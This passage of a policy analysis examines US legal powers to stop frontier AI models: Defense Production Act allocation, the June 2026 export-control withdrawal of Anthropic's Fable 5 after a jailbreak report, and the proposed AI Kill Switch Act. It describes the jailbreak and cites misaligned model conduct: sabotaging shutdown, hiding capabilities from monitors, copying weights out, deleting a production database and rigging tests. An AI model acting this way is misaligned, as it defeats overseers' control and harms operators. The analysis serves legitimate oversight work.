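The best case for using the Act to halt a model relies on the president's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and the order would target the compute provider instead of the developer. A frontier model needs processors, data centres and usually cloud services, which fit those terms fairly naturally. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) has argued that Title I covers the specialised chips used for AI, though it wanted the government to acquire them for a public cloud. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker argues more broadly that because AI depends on hardware and computing capacity, a law that can set priorities for their use is an important security tool. He suggests that the allocation power might best be kept for an emergency.

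The Commerce Department's regulations strengthen the case. They provide for a type of allocation order called a directive, which can require a person to act or refrain from acting. Their examples include an order to "stop or reduce production of an item" and one to prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. Another type, the allotment, sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a particular use, and on a literal reading that maximum could be zero.

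To halt a model, the president would first make any findings the Act required. The Commerce Secretary would then send directives to the main compute providers, forbidding them to let anyone use their machines to run or train the named model, and the providers would cut off the jobs. The halt would not depend on the developer agreeing or on the model obeying an instruction to stop. It could also cover stolen copies if they were running on the machines of a company that had received a directive and could recognise them.

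Closing a business this way has a precedent. The Act's allocation clause closely follows the wording of a Second World War statute, which the War Production Board used in October 1942 to order the country's non-essential gold mines to shut down. When the owners sought compensation, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government had not taken their property.

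Compute providers would also have a good reason to comply. The Act protects companies from liability for damages when they obey an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that cut off a customer at the government's request could otherwise be sued for breach of contract.

But the board closed the gold mines to free their miners and equipment for metals that mattered more to the war, not because it considered gold dangerous. The main objection to using the allocation power against a model is that the power exists to distribute scarce goods. A model that threatens public safety does not create a shortage of processors, and stopping it serves a different purpose from giving the processors to someone who needs them more.

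Other wording in the statute supports this objection. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two findings that the president must make: that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in another way without serious disruption to the civilian market. The report presents these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but the Act requires them only for controlling the "general distribution" of a material in the marketplace. Government lawyers could therefore argue that an order about one model does not require them.

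The Commerce Department's own regulations would still be an obstacle. They reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet defence needs because supply is too low, or where such orders would severely disrupt the economy. They also call for the burden to be shared equitably among suppliers. The department could amend the regulations, but doing so during an emergency to justify an order it had already decided on would invite a legal challenge.

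The government might instead claim that it needed the processors for defence work. Computing for AI is in heavy demand, so the claim would be plausible in some circumstances. But once the military had the capacity it said it needed, the government could not use that claim to justify taking more, and the developer could move the model to other machines. Officials could also try using the priorities power to place rated orders for so much computing that none was left for the model. That would be expensive, and it would displace many other customers before it stopped the model.

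Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein raised the doctrine when discussing the retraining of Claude, and it applies at least as strongly here. Congress wrote the allocation clause for metals and factories, and presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. But the Act openly lets the government direct industry, so a judge could not easily say that Congress never contemplated such orders.

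If a model were disabling power stations, compute providers might comply with an order under the Act within hours, and a judge might be slow to intervene. An order based on worrying test results, before the model had caused any harm, would probably be far more vulnerable to a court challenge. This is a serious weakness in a power meant to stop models, because the best time to stop one that may escape control is before it does any damage. When the government took two models offline in June 2026, it relied on export-control law instead of the Act.

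### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the following month. That revival ran only until January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later law extended it to 30 September.

The current extension is part of a temporary funding law. On 1 September 2026, the House voted 370 to 48 for the bill, which moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that it became law the next day. The expiring provisions, including the allocation power, were therefore still in force in early December 2026, but would lapse within days unless Congress acted.

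Another temporary funding law seemed likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds as expecting one that would last until February or March. It would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included a separate section to do so, as it had in the September law. The administration evidently planned to keep using Title I. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 4 December, sets out procedures for rated orders and allocation orders to increase energy supplies.

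If the Act lapsed, a few provisions would survive, including the protection from liability, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, and the government's power to review foreign investment. None of them would let the president allocate computing power.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031 and let a president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under the bill, a president who wanted to withhold computing from a model would most likely have to declare a national emergency first, and would still have to show that the allocation power covered the action.

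## How did the US government take two models offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No administration had used that law to restrict access to an AI model before. The department's order applied only to foreigners and did not mention a shutdown, but the public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

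### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to find weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

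Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic, cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government had approved it. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected.

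On Thursday evening, two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

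Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Axios' source at the company, the government phoned at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. Fable was still running when the deadline passed. Anthropic complied after receiving a written legal order at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

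The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), its main sentence required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

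### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations. A company must apply to BIS for a license before exporting a controlled item to a restricted destination or user.

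An agency that wants to control something new ordinarily publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, which takes months. The bureau can avoid that delay by sending one company a letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular product. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Rozenshtein explains that it takes effect immediately. The bureau had already used such letters to limit Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

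Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, if a Californian company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to India. Foreign persons broadly include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated outside the United States.

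Lutnick's letter combined these rules with a new assumption that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as transferring it. Under that assumption, Anthropic would have broken the law whenever a foreign national sent Fable a question, even from inside the United States.

Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, which a company can do roughly by location. But a location, email address or payment card does not prove citizenship. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order took effect at once and carried criminal penalties, so the only safe course was to cut off everyone, including customers who reached Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

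Officials probably wanted both models offline for everyone, since they had asked for both to come down at 1 pm, before the letter about foreign access. Export law gives the department no general power to stop Americans from using an American product at home, so a ban on foreign access was perhaps the closest it could get. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users this way, it could comply with a similar order and keep a model running for Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it.

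### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its evidence. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain how the bypass made this more likely. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the fullest public argument. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

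Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results minor. It said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is what defenders do every day. The company distinguished this from a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and had not been found by any tester. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

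Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's strongest evidence, because withdrawing Fable does not protect anyone from an attack that other available models can assist equally well.

However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and its first statement was incomplete. On 12 June it described the bypass as a way of finding a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The omission may not have mattered much, because every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report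 at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

The government could still reasonably worry about undiscovered flaws. Only Fable's safeguards separated it from the far more dangerous abilities of Mythos, and one successful bypass made others more likely. But that concern is a stronger reason for more testing than for an immediate worldwide withdrawal. The public evidence supports Anthropic's description of this bypass better than Sacks's.

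Anthropic's conduct may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported another grievance, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Export law fits that concern better than it fits the jailbreak, but the concern would not explain restrictions on every foreigner.

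Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Amazon had called on Thursday night and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so officials had less than a day to evaluate Amazon's findings. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to impose a licence requirement by letter.

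### How the controls came off

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff talked to officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own. According to Semafor, the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

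Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. This order is surprising if the bypass was the main concern. It was presumably chosen because officials could vet a short list of institutions but not hundreds of millions of people.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

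It is hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to this decision. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the improvement can't fully explain why the government changed its mind.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Fortune (2026) interpreted the promise of early access as an attempt to avoid another delayed release. Lutnick's second letter cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department had thus used an export restriction to gain influence over when and how Anthropic releases its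 models, a power that export law does not obviously give it.

### Doubts about the legal basis

The main doubt is whether someone who uses a model remotely has received an export. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and users only sent questions and got back answers. As Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

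The bureau had taken a similar view for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that customers who use software over the internet, without receiving its code or the technology behind it, are not receiving an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau could already control remote use.

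Government lawyers could answer that remote use can give away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the bureau has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the form a computer executes. Skilled people can sometimes do this, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy has limits, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities through distillation. But the risk of distillation applies to any hosted model, so accepting the government's argument would bring a large part of the cloud AI industry under export control.

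Another theory treats the model's answers as the exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This avoids the problem of remote use, because the answer does reach the user. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use. The theory might justify blocking answers about hacking, but it would not justify stopping people abroad from using Fable for unrelated requests, such as recipes.

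Export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves. However, a control on weights alone would have affected only people with direct access to them, such as some of Anthropic's foreign staff, and not Fable's ordinary users.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, a regulation on "military-intelligence" users and uses, is tied to a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but he used it to restrict everyone who was not American, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The second provision, in the 2018 Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broader, so it probably gives the government a stronger argument, but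 an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. It also does not settle whether remote use is an export.

Sanctions law might have been an alternative, since the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay considers it an even weaker basis, partly because the statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

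On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm to Legion. Anthropic, which had the most to lose and knew the facts best, had not gone to court. Any developer in its position would have a similar incentive to settle, because it would want the same officials' goodwill for its next release. The government may therefore be able to use a legally doubtful power several times before a judge rules on it.

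### Executive Order 14409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary process for dealing with powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

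Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

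Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees a stark contradiction between this clause and the action against Anthropic. The contradiction is certainly political, but probably not legal. The clause creates no licensing power, but it doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have, and another section expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order did not prevent Lutnick from sending his letter, though it could not have been the letter's legal basis.

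The order also leaves out much that a halting power would need. Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a company to halt a model already in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps if developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find a danger. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Under Biden's 2023 order, evasion of human control was one of the dangers that could make a model subject to reporting. Trump's order tests for cyber capabilities, so a model that is good at deceiving its overseers but poor at hacking could fall outside the definition of a covered model.

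OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early version of the voluntary process before the framework existed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the launch because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

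OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government customers' names and the government responded with feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". After CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

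The official was right about the law. No statute or order required OpenAI to wait, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without a licence. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that began with a memorandum OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

OpenAI had just seen the government act against Anthropic, a competitor that had refused an informal request. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, has called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". The action against Anthropic doesn't explain everything, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before then. But Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination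 of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

### Authority over a company

The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Officials were worried about misuse by hackers and foreign spies, and neither model resisted being withdrawn. The case is good evidence that the US government can make a developer withdraw a hosted model within hours, even on disputed legal grounds. But it is almost no evidence about whether the developer could have stopped a model that was trying to keep running.

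The order restricted who could receive the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. The company could have kept using both internally, or continued a training run, as long as only its American staff had access. Export controls would therefore have been poorly suited to the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, where there were no customers to cut off.

Export controls are better suited to one kind of loss of control, in which a model copies its weights to a server abroad. Technology would then have crossed a border, so the government would not need the disputed theory about remote use. But a licence requirement binds only the people and companies that export something. The government could punish a developer for failing to prevent the escape, and so encourage better security beforehand, but this would not stop the copy already running overseas.

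## What would the AI Kill Switch Act let the government do?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Neither chamber has voted on it. Lieu (2026) argued in *AI is already too powerful* that the June order against Anthropic showed the government needs such a law, because officials had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies".

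Several published summaries misstate when the government could use the new power, so the bill's wording matters. Lieu's office posted a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as introduced ten days later. It gives the same thresholds and penalties and quotes the same exclusion for testing, so the sponsors probably changed little.

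### Which companies and models it covers

The bill applies to a "covered entity" that operates a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. SB 1047 set the same dollar threshold but also required a minimum number of computing operations.

A test based only on cost does little to catch models that developers train cheaply with better algorithms, though it might catch more of them if "developed" is read broadly. Broadband Breakfast describes the test as the cost of training, but development could also include experiments, failed runs and the computing used to produce training data. Under that broader reading, a model could qualify even if its final training run cost well under $100 million.

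The definition of an AI system also includes software that "operates autonomously" by using AI, so it probably covers the program around an agent as well as the model.

A company has to meet three conditions to be a covered entity. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

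None of these conditions requires the company to have developed the model. A cloud company that resells another firm's model could qualify if it earned enough from the sales. A company that only rents out processors would not qualify, so the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty on cluster operators. The bill would probably also not cover a developer that publishes weights for download without hosting the model, or a laboratory that has spent billions on training but has not started selling anything.

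The revenue condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means a single model, a new model could not meet the condition, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been outside the bill until at least January 2027. If the phrase means all of a company's covered models together, an established developer would meet the condition from the day it released a new model. The second reading fits the bill's purpose much better, but the wording allows either.

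The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year afterwards. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities, how companies make the weights available, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI abilities relevant to national security. CISA could use this process to cover unprofitable laboratories or publishers of open weights, though the bill exempts any company that provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

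The bill itself defines a security incident and gives CISA no power to decide which incidents are covered, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would have that power. CISA could therefore correct mistakes about who is covered, but not about what counts as an incident.

### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to stop the model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend access for particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology.

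The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so a court would probably expect a shutdown to involve something more, such as closing the programs that agents run on.

The power to suspend particular accounts is mainly a response to misuse. A company would have to be able to cut off any account, user or pattern of use that it or the Secretary identified as risking a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the terms of service. As written, the bill requires a company to have this capability, but does not clearly require it to suspend an account whenever the Secretary identifies one, unless the Secretary also issues an emergency order.

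The bill includes "throttling" a system, meaning slowing it down, in a list of measures that CISA would have to consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Throttling is not one of the four required actions, although the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that developers would have to be able to do it. CISA would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA might therefore create the "graduated response framework" that the press release describes, but the bill itself does not establish one.

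The bill also doesn't specify how quickly the shutdown system must work or whether anyone must test it. SB 1047 at least required a "prompt" shutdown. CISA could include a time limit and a testing requirement in its rule, but it would have only 90 days to write the rule. It would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies might have to build their systems before seeing those standards.

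Covered companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed only 72 hours. Fifteen days is a long time in an emergency, particularly because the Secretary could not issue orders without knowing that an incident had happened. The Secretary could learn of one sooner from a victim, or use the bill's subpoena power to demand documents, but the company would usually know first.

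### Which incidents would trigger the power

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that "a covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four types of covered incident and excludes any that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

| Covered incident | Must harm have occurred? | Whose conduct counts? |
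|---|---|---|
| "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a model | No | Anyone's, including the model's |
| Conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | The model's |
| "Concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | The model's |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | No | The model's |

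The triggers for sabotage and concealment set this bill apart from other powers that officials have used or considered. If an engineer told a deployed model to stop and the model rewrote the script meant to stop it, the Secretary could issue an order even if nobody had been harmed. The instruction only has to be "lawful", so it could come from the company or the government. Neither the Defense Production Act nor export-control law treats such behaviour as grounds for halting a model, and Biden's 2023 executive order only required such models to be reported.

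The concealment trigger will be harder to use. If a model hides an ability from the software monitoring it, nobody will know there is an incident to report. Developers are most likely to discover concealment through tests designed to expose it, and the bill excludes what happens in those tests.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

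- disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes"
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization
- "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism"
- gaining unauthorized access to its own weights

Rozen (2026), in the Reuters article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, paraphrased this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. But the definition does not mention risk, and its main test is the model's goal. The difference could matter in a case from Lieu's op-ed, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The agent's operator may well have wanted it to fix the mismatch, but not by deleting the database.

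A company could argue that a model that pursues an intended goal by forbidden means does not meet the definition. The Secretary could reply that the examples include disobeying instructions, which concerns means. The Secretary probably has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding unintended actions to the definition.

The definition is also very broad if read literally. Its four examples are not exhaustive, so an ordinary coding agent that rigged a test to make its work look finished might qualify. Its developer would then have to report the episode within 15 days, and CISA could receive so many trivial reports that it missed a serious one. The Secretary could not respond to a trivial incident with a shutdown, though, because any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

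The bill is weaker on misuse. If a hacker used a model to cause $100 million of damage, that would probably qualify as a covered incident, because the developer did not intend the model to help. But discovering a way around a model's safeguards would not qualify on its own. That was the situation with Fable 5 in June, when no one had reported deaths or large losses and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own.

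The bill therefore probably would not have let the Secretary take Anthropic's models offline, even though Lieu's press release says it "addresses the problems" caused by that episode. The bill also does not restrict the Commerce Department's use of export controls, so officials could improvise in the same way again.

### How an order would work

An emergency order could include any of the four listed actions, as well as actions not on the list. The Secretary could therefore order a company to throttle a model, but the company might be unable to comply if CISA had never required it to build that capability.

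The Secretary could start with a shutdown if the incident was serious enough. In his op-ed, Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the bill's text contains no such sequence. The Secretary would also have no express duty to weigh the harm an order might cause, for example to a hospital that relied on the model. The bill mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only as something for CISA to consider when writing its rules.

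After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the recorded data about what the system did. It would also have to notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Keeping the weights would make the shutdown reversible, and investigators could use the preserved weights and telemetry to work out what had gone wrong.

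CISA would then have to verify that the company had complied, using an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. This is better than relying on the company's word, but checking the company's compliance would not necessarily reveal a copy of the model running somewhere else. DW pointed out that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. The Secretary could order a company to stop a model but would have no means of stopping it directly.

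The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending an order while it considers the case.

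Only the company subject to the order would have these rights. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable in June, would need another legal basis for a challenge. The Secretary would have to report each order and the reasons for it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might learn little about incidents that did not lead to an order.

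A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for violating the bill's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum as $20 million "per violation", which greatly understates the cost of defying an order for weeks.

Even so, a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine would be less than the revenue it would lose by obeying. The government might therefore rely more on another provision, which lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for "appropriate relief". The bill has no criminal penalties, which Lutnick was able to threaten in June.

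Another clause could undermine the fines. Under the bill, a violation caused by "a technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for minor faults in a reporting system. But an off switch that fails during an emergency also has a technical defect, and the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty. Congress could easily fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

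### What the bill leaves out

The four required actions do not include stopping a training run, which was the first part of SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. A company could take a model out of service and keep training it. The Secretary might argue that "shut down" includes training, or that an order can go beyond the four actions. Those arguments would be weaker for a new model still in its first training run, because it might not yet have used $100 million of computing.

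Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model learns from answers it produces, and an order to stop all inference would interrupt that training. CISA could also reduce the gap by rule, since the measures it must consider include control over a model's "compute allocation", which could include the computing used to train it.

Models that a company uses only internally also appear to be outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill this way and notes that the July 2026 breach involved an unreleased model. The text is less clear, because the condition about third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered technology depends only on cost. A company that qualifies by selling one large model might therefore have the same duties for another that it keeps in-house, but a judge could just as easily decide that the duties apply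 only to the technology the company sells. CISA could resolve this by rule because it can update both definitions.

Because the bill requires that an incident "has occurred", the Secretary could not act on a prediction, however well founded. Many descriptions of the bill omit this limit. Lieu's press release refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models "that the government deems too dangerous". CISA could require companies to have measures ready to use if there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", but it could not make a rule letting the Secretary issue an order before an incident has occurred.

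This restriction matters less for a model that resists control than for one that people misuse. A deployed model's first small attempt to interfere with its own shutdown would already count as an incident, so the Secretary could act before any disaster. If people misused a model, the Secretary would usually have to wait for deaths or very large losses before acting.

The exclusion of structured testing is harder to justify in its present form. It is meant to protect testing, since testers deliberately provoke models into behaving badly, and companies might test less if every bad result could lead to a government order. But tests also provide much of the evidence that a model is dangerous. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, supports the bill by noting that "in controlled testing" advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and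 copy themselves to outside servers. None of those results would count as a covered incident under the bill. If a company released a model that had sabotaged its shutdown in every test, the Secretary could not act until the model did so again in use.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", but it also mentions "other structured testing" without defining the term. A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. Congress would have to make that change, because CISA could not amend the definition of an incident.

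The bill also has no rules for restarting a model. An order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to say what the company must do to get it lifted. The 48-hour limit on petitions would usually pass before the company had fixed the problem, and the bill gives it no later chance to show that it had. As Anthropic did in June, the company would then have to negotiate its model's return, and officials could ask for unrelated concessions. The Secretary could avoid this by including conditions for restart in each order.

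### Support, opposition and progress

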